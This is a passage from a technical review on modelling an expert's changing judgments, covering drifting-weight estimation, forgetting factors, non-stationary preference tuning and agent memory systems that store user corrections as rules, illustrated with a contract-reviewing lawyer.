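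Nobody knows what the real clinicians believed, so Hüyük and colleagues measured accuracy on seven simulated experts. Each made 500 choices among real patients. One had a fixed standard, three learned from results in different ways, one switched suddenly to the correct weights halfway through, and one approached them steadily. The last was a *regressing* expert, who approached the correct weights until halfway and then slid back to the starting point. The table gives the average error in the estimated weights for five of the seven, with lower numbers better:

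| Method | Fixed | Bayesian learner | Sudden | Steady | Regressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, nothing learned | 0.477 | 0.395 | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| One fixed standard | 0.252 | 0.206 | 0.262 | 0.165 | 0.154 |
| Five separate intervals | 0.294 | 0.369 | 0.333 | 0.289 | 0.292 |
| Five intervals, split at detected changes | 0.272 | 0.334 | 0.294 | 0.282 | 0.278 |
| Parametric version | 0.120 | 0.140 | 0.234 | 0.153 | 0.147 |
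| Gaussian-process version | 0.201 | 0.178 | 0.150 | 0.134 | 0.140 |

Fitting each interval separately did worse than ignoring change. The estimates were too noisy because each interval had about 100 choices and shared no information with the others. For the regressing expert, they were worse than learning nothing. A developer who refits the lawyer's weights from scratch every month would probably have the same problem.

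The gain over a fixed standard was large for the sudden expert but small for the regressing one, where the difference between 0.154 and 0.140 is about one standard error. The parametric version also had an advantage with the Bayesian learner, because the researchers gave it the noise settings they had used to simulate that learner.

An agent mainly needs to predict choices, and the results for moving weights are less favourable on that task. Hüyük and colleagues also measured the error in each method's predicted probabilities. For the regressing expert, the errors were nearly the same, at 0.025 for the fixed model and 0.023 for the Gaussian-process version. For the sudden expert, the fixed model's error was 0.064 and the Gaussian-process version's was 0.029. When the expert's standard was fixed, the Gaussian-process version's error was about twice the fixed model's, 0.047 against 0.024. Moving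 weights are therefore most useful when the change is large, and they make predictions worse when there is no change.

### What a changing expert reveals

Drift usually makes a person's standard harder to infer, but the way someone changes can also be informative. Giles and Chan showed this in 2020 with an example in which a person chooses between two actions, one of which usually produces an apple and the other a banana. An observer wants to know which fruit the person prefers.

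Suppose a person can take either of two actions, and each gives an apple half the time and a banana half the time. A person who already knows these odds has no reason to prefer either action, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer. Someone still learning the odds can reveal more. If they try the first action, get an apple and then tend to repeat the action, an observer can infer that they like apples. If they tend to switch instead, they probably prefer bananas. When each action reliably gives a particular fruit, an observer learns more from the person who already knows this, because each choice reveals their preference directly.

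Giles and Chan found similar results in larger simulations. In one environment, they designed four different goals that all led to the same settled behaviour. An observer could never tell the goals apart by watching a settled demonstrator, but could eventually identify the right one by watching a learner. In small random environments, a single demonstration by a learner was less informative than one by a settled demonstrator, but a series of demonstrations by a learner was more informative. The settled demonstrator showed only how to do the task well, while the learner also reacted to mistakes and accidents.

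In a grid world, the learner was more informative than the settled demonstrator only when demonstrators acted with a lot of randomness. When they acted with little, the settled one was more informative. The observer also needs a roughly correct model of the demonstrator. Treating a settled demonstrator as a learner, or a learner as settled, gave the true goal a probability barely above the 4% of a blind guess. Getting only the details of the learning process wrong did much less harm. In one case, the true goal still had a probability of at least 20% across most of the settings tested.

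These were all simulations, and the observer saw the outcomes the learner was reacting to. For the lawyer, an informative outcome might be a data leak whose cost the company could not recover. If she starts demanding exceptions the week after, this suggests that she cares about unrecoverable losses and not just about matching the template. The developer can draw this conclusion only if the record includes the leak as well as the edits.

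### Is later behaviour better?

Some methods learn more from a changing demonstrator by assuming that the demonstrator improves. Hüyük and colleagues tested two of them on recovering the true weights ρ. T-REX learns from ranked examples. Without a ranking, it treats later choices as better than earlier ones. I-SPI assumes that behaviour improves step by step, which here means that choices become less random.

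T-REX had errors between 1.43 and 1.48 for all seven simulated experts, about three times the error of 0.477 from assuming equal weights, mainly because of the case mix. How well the expert chooses does not affect which patients arrive, so a late decision about very sick patients can turn out worse than an early one about healthier patients. I-SPI did about as well as assuming a fixed standard. Even the parametric version was barely better than that assumption for the regressing expert, with an error of 0.246 compared with 0.251.

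Real people don't reliably improve either. Gunawan and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which each participant made more than 800 simple decisions. Average accuracy fell from about 90% at the start to just above 80% at the end. Of the three participants whose results they show individually, one stayed about the same, one got worse and one got better. Fatigue or boredom may explain much of the decline, and changes within a laboratory session may not resemble changes over a career. Still, a method that assumes improvement would be wrong for at least one of the three.

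The mistake would be serious for the lawyer. Her weight on notice periods is 0 in December, when she made her latest decisions, so a method that ranks later decisions higher would imply that she has learned that notice periods don't matter.

### Abrupt changes, few cases and missing features

PsyTrack estimates a sudden change in a weight as a gradual one, especially when q is small. If w₂ stayed at 0 for a year before the court ruling, its estimated step size will be close to 0, so the model will adapt slowly to the ruling. Refitting q afterwards helps, but only once enough new decisions have come in.

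Schumacher and colleagues tested how much this matters with 14 people who each made 800 judgments about colours. The instructions switched between speed and accuracy every 48 trials, while the difficulty changed in smaller steps. They compared a random walk with three models that allow jumps. A model with mostly small steps and occasional very large ones fitted nine people best, and a mixture of small steps and jumps fitted the other five, so the random walk was not the best model for anyone. However, the experiment was designed to cause jumps, and all four models reproduced the general pattern of responses quite well.

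The choice of smooth model can also matter. In *Neural Superstatistics for Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Cognitive Models* (2022), a more flexible Gaussian process gave sharper predictions of unseen data than a random walk did, although the two gave very similar results overall.

Hüyük and colleagues also simulated a sudden change, in which clinicians started using MELD a third of the way through 2,500 decisions and stopped two thirds of the way through. The Gaussian-process version had an error of 0.308, and change-point detection, which split the data into five intervals at the changes it detected, had an error of 0.310. With more data and abrupt changes, change-point detection no longer did noticeably worse than the Gaussian-process version.

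When the developer knows the date of a possible change, they can include it in the model. PsyTrack has a second step size for the gaps between training sessions, so that weights can change sharply overnight but only gradually during the day. The developer could likewise allow a large step in w₂ on the day of the ruling, and in w₃ at the start and end of the busy season, then use the expert's later decisions to estimate whether the weight had changed.

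Few experts provide as much data as the animals in these studies. The gerbils made about 4,700 choices each and the rat 12,500, while the lawyer reviews 1,000 clauses a year. In the 2018 simulations by Roy and colleagues, the estimated step sizes came closer to the true ones as the number of trials rose towards 64,000. Schumacher and colleagues recovered sensible paths from 800 decisions per person, but they also had response times, which add information to the verdicts. With one year of clauses, the developer may do better to choose a small step size by hand and check it on later decisions than to trust an estimate.

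A feature missing from the model is harder to notice, because weights that change over time can absorb its effect. In the 2018 paper, a model of the rats' choices without information about the previous trial was never more than 90% confident in a prediction. Adding that information improved its score on held-out choices by 20%. The transplant study probably also lacks a relevant feature. Hüyük and colleagues attribute the temporary fall in the importance of INR and creatinine to the growing use of exceptions, which gave priority to patients with special conditions such as liver cancer. Those exceptions were not among the eight features. Clinicians may have weighed INR and creatinine as before for patients without exceptions.

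The lawyer is stricter with hospital contracts, which the record doesn't identify, and this would cause the same error. As hospital work grows to a quarter of the total, a model with moving weights would lower her threshold θ from 2 to about 1.3, and she would appear to be gradually getting stricter with everyone. Sorting the model's errors by client would reveal the mistake, because the model would predict too few returns for hospitals and too many for other clients.

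## How much weight to give recent and old corrections

One way to keep a model current is to let each of its weights change separately over time. A simpler way is to fit an ordinary model, with fixed weights, and vary how much each past correction counts in the fit. The main choice is then how fast old corrections should lose their influence.

### Windows, restarts and forgetting factors

*Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) describes three standard methods. A *sliding window* keeps only the most recent W corrections. A *restart* discards all past corrections at certain moments and begins again. *Exponential forgetting* keeps every correction, but each time a new one arrives, it multiplies the weight of all the older ones by a *forgetting factor* g, between 0 and 1. At g = 0.95, the newest correction has a weight of 1, the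 one before it 0.95, and the one ten places back 0.60.

In the form that Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, give for averages, the estimate is

m = Σ gᵏyₖ / Σ gᵏ

where yₖ is the correction made k corrections ago. In a long record the weights add up to 1/(1 − g). At g = 0.95 that is 20, so the whole history counts for as much as 20 new corrections.

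The methods respond differently to a sudden change such as the court ruling. With g = 0.95, half the weight is on the new standard after 14 cases and nine tenths after 45. A window of 39 cases takes 20 cases to reach half but only 36 to reach nine tenths. A restart on the day of the ruling removes the old standard at once, but it also removes everything the agent learned about low caps from the lawyer's first year, unless the developer restarts only the weight on data breaches.

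*DARLING* (2026) contrasts restarts at set times, which the developer has to space according to how much change to expect, with restarts triggered by evidence of a change. Waiting for evidence suits rare, abrupt changes, but it brings back the detection delays and false alarms of drift detectors. *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (2021) says restarts have an advantage over a window because they need no stored history, but storage hardly matters at 1,000 clauses a year.

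### Noise against lag

Suppose the lawyer's lowest acceptable cap rises by d with every correction, and each figure she writes in differs from her underlying standard by independent noise with standard deviation s. For a long record, the exponentially weighted average is

m = (1 − g) Σ gᵏyₖ

Its variance is the sum of the squared weights times s²:

s²(1 − g)² Σ g²ᵏ = s²(1 − g)²/(1 − g²) = s²(1 − g)/(1 + g)

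The average also lags behind her, because a correction made k corrections ago reflects a standard that was lower by kd. The expected lag is

d(1 − g) Σ kgᵏ = d·g/(1 − g)

The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the lag. With s = 1 and d = 0.01, it comes to:

| g | Variance | Lag | Mean squared error | Typical error in her caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.053 | 0.09 | 0.061 | 2.5 points |
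| 0.93 | 0.036 | 0.13 | 0.054 | 2.3 points |
| 0.95 | 0.026 | 0.19 | 0.062 | 2.5 points |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.985 | 9.9 points |

The last column uses the noise of 10 points from the previous section, so her standard rises by 10 points over 100 corrections. Values between 0.90 and 0.95 work about equally well. At 0.99 the estimate is very steady but almost 10 points out of date.

The best value is roughly g = 1 − (2d/s)^(2/3), which gives 0.93 here. If she drifted ten times more slowly, it would be 0.98. If she did not drift at all, a g of 0.99 would give a typical error of 0.7 points, compared with 1.6 for a g of 0.95. A high g therefore works well for someone whose standard is stable, but it causes large errors for someone whose standard is moving.

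A window that averages the last W corrections has variance s²/W and lag d(W − 1)/2. Both match the exponential average exactly when W = (1 + g)/(1 − g), which is why the comparison above paired g = 0.95 with 39 cases. Scheduled restarts do worse under steady drift, because the estimate is very noisy just after each restart and stale just before the next. Even with the best spacing, about every 60 corrections, their mean squared error averages 0.107 over the cycle, twice the lowest error of the window or the exponential average.

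Theoretical work on bandit problems has led to similar conclusions. Wang and colleagues also split the error into a part from drift and a part from noise. They report that windows, weighting and restarts had guarantees of the same order for linear models, and that each method required knowing the total amount of drift in advance. They also say that weighting can work better in practice than restarts when change is gradual.

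For sudden changes, Garivier and Moulines proved that windows and discounting both come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible result. They also proved that a method that adapts well to sudden changes must lose more when nothing changes. If a method's losses grow only with the logarithm of the number of choices, T, when nothing changes, then sudden changes can raise its losses to at least order T/log T, which is nearly as bad as losing on every choice.

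The developer doesn't know d, but the record contains some information about it. The developer can try several values of g, predict each correction from the earlier ones alone, and keep the value with the smallest error. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), which concerns robots and people who adjust to each other, similarly uses validation data to learn how fast to discount old observations. As with an estimated step size, a year of little change before the ruling would make the model slow to adapt to it.

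### Discounting in a preference-tuned language model

The same idea carries over to fine-tuning. Son and colleagues call their method Non-Stationary Direct Preference Optimization, or NS-DPO. It starts from a Bradley-Terry model in which the hidden quality score r depends on time:

P(a preferred to a′ at time t) = σ(r(a, t) − r(a′, t))

The aim is to learn the score at the current time T. Let h be the score of the version the expert preferred minus the score of the other, both computed from the model's own probabilities as in ordinary direct preference optimisation. Training then minimises

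Σ g^(T − t − 1) × (−log σ(h))

where t is the time step of each pair. A pair from the latest step has full weight, and setting g = 1 gives back the ordinary method. The developer has to record when the expert made each choice, but the training is otherwise the same.

Son and colleagues proved a bound on how much worse the tuned model's responses can be than those of the best model for current preferences. Part of the bound comes from limited, noisy data and part from drift. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound grows with the square root of the total drift and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Without drift, halving the bound for standard methods takes only four times as much.

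The proof covers simple models whose scores are linear in fixed features, and it assumes a steady supply of pairs at every time step. It also sets g from the total drift, which the developer would have to know.

In the first NS-DPO experiment, a simulated preference stayed fixed for 33 time steps, rotated gradually to a different one over the next 33, and then stayed fixed until step 100. Each step had 20 pairs. NS-DPO ranked more than 80% of new pairs correctly for any g from 0.5 to 0.97. A sliding window covering the last 33 steps eventually did as well but took longer to train, and its performance fell as the window grew to include conflicting pairs.

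The other experiments fine-tuned a language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

- **Gradual change in opinions.** The preferences moved from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO scored above 60% and methods without discounting about 55%. Writing the date into the prompt instead of discounting made no meaningful difference.
- **Gradual change from helpfulness to safety.** The labels came from two scoring functions of an automatic reward model. NS-DPO beat the ordinary method by more than 10 percentage points.
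- **Sudden change.** One reward model supplied the labels before step 51, 66 or 81 and another did so afterwards. NS-DPO led by as much as 20 points when the change came late and affected most pairs. When it affected no more than 70% of them, the two methods were about equal.

With no change at all, discounting cost nothing noticeable.

All these experiments simulated the drift, and their preferences came from formulas, reward models and national surveys instead of one person. In some of the experiments on helpfulness and safety, Son and colleagues also set g from the date of the change, which someone following a real expert would seldom know. For a change at step 81, their formula gives g = 0.76, which leaves pairs from before the change with less than 1% of full weight.

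The forgetting factors don't transfer directly either, because the language-model experiments had 100 or more pairs per time step. At g = 0.95 per step, their weights added up to the equivalent of at least 2,000 full pairs, while the weights in the lawyer's record add up to 20 full corrections if g = 0.95 is applied per correction.

### Later work on real people

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists changing preferences as one direction for future research. Some later studies have used real people's judgments over time, but none of those discussed below tests NS-DPO on a single expert.

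In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analyzed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons within about two weeks. On average, people changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6–20% of the time.

The researchers fitted a separate model to each person, using a version of direct preference optimisation. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group. In the least stable group, models trained on the first, third or fourth session also became significantly less accurate as more questions passed. Independent slips alone would make errors frequent from the start but would not make them increase. The increase therefore suggests real drift, though more careless answers in later sessions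 could also cause it.

That ambiguity matters for the choice of g. Keswani and colleagues argue that putting more weight on recent choices suits a legitimate change of mind, while random variation is better handled by a method that tolerates noise. In the formulas above, if an expert is merely inconsistent, discounting their older corrections adds variance and removes no lag. Keswani and colleagues also found that choices alone rarely show why a person changed.

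*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) avoids most of the problem by comparing only judgments made close together in time. It uses ratings from 50 people who continuously scored an AI agent as it learned to play games. It converts each window of ten consecutive ratings, about five seconds, into 45 pairwise comparisons, treating small differences as ties. If a person becomes harsher overall, all their later scores fall but the comparisons within a window stay the same, so old windows remain useful without discounting.

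This removes a shift in the expert's threshold but not a change in what counts, such as the one the ruling caused, because two clauses judged on the same afternoon before the ruling can still be in the wrong order by the new standard. The evidence that these ratings drifted is also thin. Ji and Chen show that similar behaviour received very different scores, but inconsistency without drift would produce that too.

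### How discounting erases rules for rare cases

Time-based discounting gives older corrections less weight. This is reasonable for common clauses, because newer corrections replace the old ones, but for rare clauses there are no newer corrections to replace them.

Suppose one clause in a hundred states the cap in a foreign currency, and the lawyer always returns it because a fall in the exchange rate would shrink the cap. At g = 0.95, a correction made 100 cases ago keeps 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.6% of its weight, and one made 200 cases ago keeps almost none.

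The model's next prediction depends on how the developer fits it. Many models include a starting assumption to keep estimates sensible when data are scarce. Suppose this assumption counts as one imaginary case with a 12% chance of return, the rate for clauses with nothing wrong. After ten foreign-currency clauses, all returned, a model without discounting predicts a return with probability (0.12 + 10)/11 = 92%. With discounting, the ten cases have a total weight of about 0.006 when the next one arrives, and the prediction is 13%, so the agent recommends signing even though she has never signed a foreign-currency clause.

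If the starting assumption fades at the same rate as the data, the estimate is kept but becomes easy to overturn. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (Goel, Bruce and Bernstein, 2020) explains why, for a method engineers use to track changing machinery. When no new data arrive about some combination of features, discounting keeps removing the old information about it, and the calculated uncertainty grows without limit. The lawyer's decision on the next clause with that combination then gets more than 99% of the weight, so one slip would overwrite a rule she had applied ten times.

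A higher forgetting factor would protect her foreign-currency rule, since at g = 0.99 a correction keeps 37% of its weight after 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰). But as the earlier table shows, 0.99 makes the model slow to follow a standard that is moving, as her caps are. No single forgetting factor suits both.

Fine-tuned language models can lose old rules even without a forgetting factor, because later training may overwrite earlier training. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) cites work in which adapting to new preferences weakened earlier behaviour, and larger studies in which the loss was often moderate and varied by task. The paper tracks both individual pairs and averages through successive rounds of training. The lawyer's developer could do the same with a small set of rare clauses, since losing a rule that applies to 1% of cases barely changes overall accuracy.

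### Ways to protect them

The most direct remedy is to reduce a correction's weight only when a new case involves the same feature, so the foreign-currency corrections keep their full weight through any number of ordinary clauses. Goel and colleagues do this for combinations of features, by limiting forgetting to the directions in which new data provide information. Their analysis leaves out measurement noise, which is a large part of the problem with human verdicts. The remedy also misses general changes in standards. If the lawyer becomes more lenient about everything, the model will keep the rules she rarely uses as strict as they were when she last applied them.

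A *floor* stops any weight from falling below a minimum. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* uses one so that old observations never disappear. The floor has to be very low because old corrections are numerous. With 1,000 corrections, g = 0.95 and a floor of 5%, the newest 59 have a total weight of 19 and the other 941 have 47, so the old standard again outweighs the new one.

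Another option is a separate forgetting rate for each feature. *Not All Is Lost* (2026) learns a decay rate for each coordinate of a user's stored preferences. Consumer data support using more than one rate. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) followed 1,554 interests in records of what people engaged with online, and found that 77% were repeatedly reinforced while 13% faded. Interests are not professional standards, though, and the lawyer's 1,000 clauses a year are too few to estimate 20 separate rates, especially for rare features. Two or three rates, which the developer assigns by judgment, seem more realistic.

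*PEARL* uses prediction errors to choose where to forget. The system tracks its uncertainty about each combination of features. Every observation lowers that uncertainty, but when an error is larger than the user's recent average, the system raises the uncertainty for that combination in proportion to the squared error. It then tries more alternatives there.

In experiments on PRISM ratings from 1,500 people, *PEARL* had an average reward of 0.641 when half of the people had their ratings reversed. Without selective forgetting it scored 0.616, while the best sliding window scored 0.560 and random choice 0.542. When nobody's ratings changed, *PEARL* scored about the same as a system that picked the response it expected to score best (0.681 against 0.684).

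These results are weaker evidence about rare rules than the design suggests. The test completely reversed each affected person's ratings, so it did not check whether some of a person's preferences survive when the rest change. The selective forgetting also applies only to the uncertainty. The network that predicts the ratings learns from a sliding window of at most the latest 2,000 observations, so it could still lose a rule for rare cases.

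Finally, the developer can ask the lawyer to confirm a rule and then exempt it from discounting. If her confirmation counts as 20 returned clauses that never lose weight, one clause signed by mistake lowers the predicted return rate only to 95%. But if she later drops the rule without saying so, it takes 20 signed foreign-currency clauses to bring the prediction down to half, which take two years to arrive. She therefore needs an easy way to withdraw a protected rule.

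| Method | Weight of a foreign-currency correction after 100 other clauses | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One factor, g = 0.95 | 0.6% | The agent loses the rule |
| One factor, g = 0.99 | 37% | The agent lags on common clauses |
| Discount on relevant cases only | 100% | The rule misses a general change |
| Separate factor of 0.999 | 90% | Too little data to choose the factor |
| Confirmed by the expert | 100% | The rule outlives her support for it |

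Discounting on relevant cases looks like the best default for a single expert, because it needs no extra estimates. Asking the lawyer to confirm a rule is worth their time when the rule rarely applies and breaking it would do serious harm.

### Instructions and silent acceptances

A forgetting factor also has to account for different kinds of evidence. Suppose the lawyer tells the agent to require an exception for data breaches, and later accepts without comment ten drafts that lack one. If all of these count equally, the ten acceptances outweigh the instruction.

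Whether they should depends on v, the share of drafts she checks. If the rule still holds, she returns 88% of the drafts she checks, and if she has dropped it, 12%. Each silent acceptance then multiplies the odds that she has dropped the rule by

(1 − 0.12v)/(1 − 0.88v)

Suppose the developer starts 98% sure that the rule holds, or odds of 49 to 1. If the expert checks every draft, each acceptance divides those odds by 7.3, so two bring them to about even. If she checks 40% of drafts, reaching even odds takes about ten acceptances. If she checks 10%, the odds after ten acceptances are still 22 to 1 in favour of the rule.

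This treats every acceptance as a separate piece of evidence, which is wrong if she stops checking for weeks at a time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that she is reading nothing. Then even if the rule holds, a run of silent acceptances of any length has at least a 20% chance of occurring. The whole run can therefore change the odds by a factor of at most 1/0.2 = 5, which leaves the rule favoured by about 10 to 1. When she may not be reading, an explicit instruction should outweigh any number of silent acceptances.

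The lawyer may read a draft and leave it uncorrected without approving of it. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) builds on the hypothesis that people watching a robot step in only once its deviations have added up, so its behaviour gets steadily worse by their standards before they correct it. If the lawyer works the same way, the drafts she accepted just before a burst of corrections are poor examples of what she wants.

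Instructions can also be wrong, because people do not always judge as they say they do. *PEARL* compared what PRISM participants said mattered to them with how hard their ratings were to predict after the reversal. For five of eight qualities, including helpfulness and factual accuracy, stronger stated preferences went with larger errors, which suggests that those statements reflected real habits. Creativity showed no such link, and the link for "values" was slightly negative. All the correlations were weak, at most 0.18, and simple automatic rules scored the responses on each quality.

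An instruction should therefore count for far more than a silent acceptance, but later evidence can outweigh it. Acceptances are strong evidence against an instruction only when the developer knows that the expert read the drafts, for instance because she edited another part of the same clause. If she fixes the cap in six drafts and leaves the missing exception alone each time, she has probably changed her mind or originally gave a broader instruction than she meant.

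## Corrections stored as written rules and memories

A forgetting factor suits a model that averages over many decisions. Many agents instead keep a person's standards as text, in a file of rules or notes that the language model reads before it starts work. The lawyer can read this file and change it with one sentence on the day of the ruling. But a written rule stays in full force until something replaces or removes it, so the system needs a policy for when a later correction should do that.

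*TellOnce* describes in unusual detail how it stores corrections to a coding agent as written rules and memories. It does not retrain the language model, and the same steps would work for contracts.

### From a correction to a rule

Suppose that, the week after the ruling, the agent recommends approving a clause and the lawyer replies, "This cap would cover a data leak. In supplier contracts, always ask for an exception for data breaches."

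The system begins with *extraction*. A language model reads the message without the surrounding conversation and looks for any sign of a lasting requirement, leaning towards yes when in doubt. If it finds one, a second call reads the recent conversation to work out what "this cap" refers to. That call lists what the user rejected, what is still acceptable and what the agent should do in future, supported by exact quotations from the message.

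*Scoping* determines where the requirement applies. In the paper's examples, "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" creates no rule, while "in this project, do not add new dependencies" immediately creates one for that project. The lawyer's phrase "in supplier contracts" sets the scope of her rule. If she had typed the missing exception into the draft without comment, the system would have had no words to quote and would have stored nothing. This limits the system's usefulness to her, because many of her corrections are silent edits.

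The system then compares the requirement with the rules it already has. If one of them is "accept a general cap of at least the contract's annual value", the new requirement is an exception to it and belongs with that rule, not in a separate entry that contradicts it. The system can also reuse, revise, replace or split existing rules. Every change must be based on the user's own words, and the system removes a requirement only if the user explicitly retracts it. For example, the system revises a stored preference for short answers if the user says "from now on, be more detailed", but not if the user says "be detailed this time".

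*TellOnce* reports separate tests of these steps. Given 192 instructions, the system ignored all 48 that applied to a single task and stored 113 of the 120 that should last. For 105 of those 120, the extracted rule kept the intended behaviour, scope and trigger. The test of updating used only 16 corrections from the logs of three real users. The system made the right kind of change in 15 cases, and in 13 of the 16 (81%, 95% confidence interval 54% to 96%) it also picked the right rule to change. Most errors came when several existing rules were closely related, as a lawyer's rules about liability caps would be.

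### From a rule to the next draft

The system stores each rule in the file with its scope, conditions, exceptions and the feedback behind it. It also tries to write a check that describes when the rule applies, what evidence to look at and what counts as a violation. One model call writes three to nine test cases for the check, and another labels them without seeing the expected answers. If the labels differ from the expected answers, the system revises the check. It still uses a clear rule as guidance when there is no reliable check, but keeps ambiguous rules inactive.

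At the start of each turn, a model selects the rules that fit the task, a step called *retrieval*. It misses more of the applicable rules as the file grows. It selected 93% of them from a file of 47 rules and 80% from a file of 497.

The agent then uses the selected rules, with a reminder that the user's current instructions come first. A checker inspects the draft and can send it back up to three times. If the checker lacks the evidence to judge, it records "unknown", which doesn't count as compliance.

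Small losses at each step add up. If a correction changes an existing rule, the chance that the right version reaches the right later task is roughly

105/120 × 13/16 × 0.93 = 66%

This figure is rough because the three rates come from different test sets and may not be independent. It also doesn't account for cases where the agent has the rule but doesn't follow it.

### Having a rule and following it

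Agents often don't obey. The researchers behind *TellOnce* took two months of one real user's coding sessions and found 142 cases in which the agent had gone against a correction. They held out 19 tasks, with 29 preferences to check, and gave six models the remaining history in different forms:

| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a widely used memory system | 42.5% |
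| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit scopes and checks | 70.1% |

With Mem0, agents violated 57.5% of the preferences. Even when given the right rule, they violated nearly half. Some repeated the rule in their plan but did not apply it in the finished work. Selecting the relevant rules made no difference here, and most of the improvement over plain text came with the checks.

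The main experiments used three simulated users, each with a fixed list of preferences. The system learned from their corrections on one set of tasks, then worked on new tasks with its rules frozen. The table gives the share of answers that violated at least one preference. PGMem is the strongest of the competing memory systems.

| Tasks | Model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | *TellOnce* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
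| ClawArena (workspace tasks) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 96.1% | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena (travel planning) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 53.6% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 47.5% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 33.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

Much of this improvement comes from good rules in plain text. On the workspace tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna violated a preference in 49.8% of answers when it had only the text of the selected rules, and checking lowered that to 34.7%. In travel planning, the text alone produced nearly all of the improvement.

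The simulated users were partly realistic. In a test on 790 moments from five AI researchers' own sessions, they stepped in at 95% of the moments when the person had made a correction, but identified the preference behind the correction only 67% of the time. More importantly for drift, they never changed their minds. The results show that rules can carry over to new work, but not how well the file would keep up with someone whose standards change repeatedly. The paper leaves that question to future work.

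### What to do with the old value

If the lawyer raises her lowest acceptable cap from 100% to 110% of annual value, the system can overwrite the old figure, delete the old entry and add a new one, or keep both with a dated note of the change. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *TSUBASA*, object to the delete operation in Mem0 and similar systems because it erases the history and hides why the person changed. Their system's "reconcile" action merges conflicting entries into one dated statement of the form "previously preferred X, but as of [date], prefers Y". The system also replaces words such as "yesterday" with calendar dates so that the entry is still clear a month later.

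Overwriting or deleting an old standard causes trouble when it is still needed. The lawyer's earlier standard applies again if a higher court reverses the ruling, or if a contract falls under another country's law. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem *state collapse* and gives the example of a new permission rule replacing an older one that still applies to an earlier release of the software. The paper adds a history of changes to the agent's memory, and each entry records the old value, the new value, the reason and the evidence. The agent normally reads the latest version and checks the history only when a question depends on it.

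*TRANSMEM* (2026) stores each change as a record the agent can retrieve. The record holds the old state, the new state, the type of change, the reason and the date from which the new state is valid. The system looks for a change only after several candidate messages have accumulated, so that one ambiguous remark doesn't create a record. To answer a question, it finds facts that resemble the question and follows links from those facts to the recorded changes. The links are necessary because a question may have no words in common with the message it depends on, as when a question about a new supplier's draft depends on a message about a court ruling.

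Keeping the old value has a modest measured benefit. Zhang and Wang report scores nearly 50% higher than Mem0's on questions about long conversations, but their full system also fine-tunes the language model on questions about the user, so the dated statements may explain little of the gain. In *EvoArena*, keeping a history improved accuracy by 1.5% on average, and by 3.7% when an agent had to complete a whole sequence of related tasks.

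The tests of *TRANSMEM* isolate the effect better. The system had the best overall score in all four of its main comparisons, with leads of 1.8 to 4.8 points, and removing the records of change lowered the score every time. But the records made little difference in identifying what the expert wants now, which is mostly what an agent needs to know. On 689 questions about the latest preference in long histories, the system scored 56.8% with a small language model, compared with 56.6% for plain retrieval. With a larger model it scored 69.2%, slightly below Zep, another memory system, at 70.5%. The gain was clearer, about five points with either model, on questions that applied a preference to a new situation.

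Still, a dated record takes only a line of text, and the developer can undo the change. The record should also include the reason. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes how the standing instructions of an open-source coding assistant developed. An early version defined the abbreviation "PWD" because the agent had once created a folder with that name. Sen later replaced the abbreviation everywhere with clearer notation and dropped the definition. Another instruction required the agent to run tests in parallel only when there were more than 100. Sen removed the condition after finding that the agent tended to underestimate the number. These are one developer's observations, without measurements, but they show why recording the reason helps. A developer can remove a rule once the mistake it was written to prevent is no longer possible, but can't tell from the rule alone when that has happened.

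Text can also disappear without anyone deciding to delete it, as when *HabitusMem* truncates a long log. Sen's assistant shows the language model at most ten earlier tasks from a chat, the first two and the most recent. An agent that worked this way would eventually lose any correction from the middle of the chat unless it kept a separate rule file.

### Holding on to stable facts and adopting new ones

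A memory system has to keep what is still true and replace what has changed. In *DynamicMem*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested these two abilities separately. They generated 15 months of activity in 16 apps for each of ten invented users, about 2.2 million tokens per user. The users' circumstances, habits and preferences changed, usually because of a season or a life event. Every quarter, they asked five memory systems about the users' current state. They scored *retention* on facts that had stayed true since the first quarter and *update* on facts that had just changed.

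All five systems handled changed preferences fairly well in the second quarter. The differences appeared as the history grew:

| System | What it does with a new statement | Score on changed preferences, second quarter | Fifth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | Stores it beside the old one | 88% | 63% |
| Plain retrieval | Stores it beside the old one | 85% | 59% |
| SimpleMem | Merges it with related memories | 89% | 47% |
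| A-Mem | Revises the existing note | 89% | 39% |

A-Mem was the worst of these at adopting new preferences but the best of all five systems at retaining habits by the end. Each time a habit recurs, A-Mem adds a linked note confirming it, which makes an old habit easier to find. Xie and colleagues conclude that what helps a system retain a stable fact often prevents it from adopting a changed one.

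The conclusion is plausible but rests on limited evidence. A-Mem was strong on habits and weak on preferences, so the two results don't show a trade-off within one kind of fact. The researchers inferred the causes from how each system works and from individual cases, without switching off any mechanism to test them.

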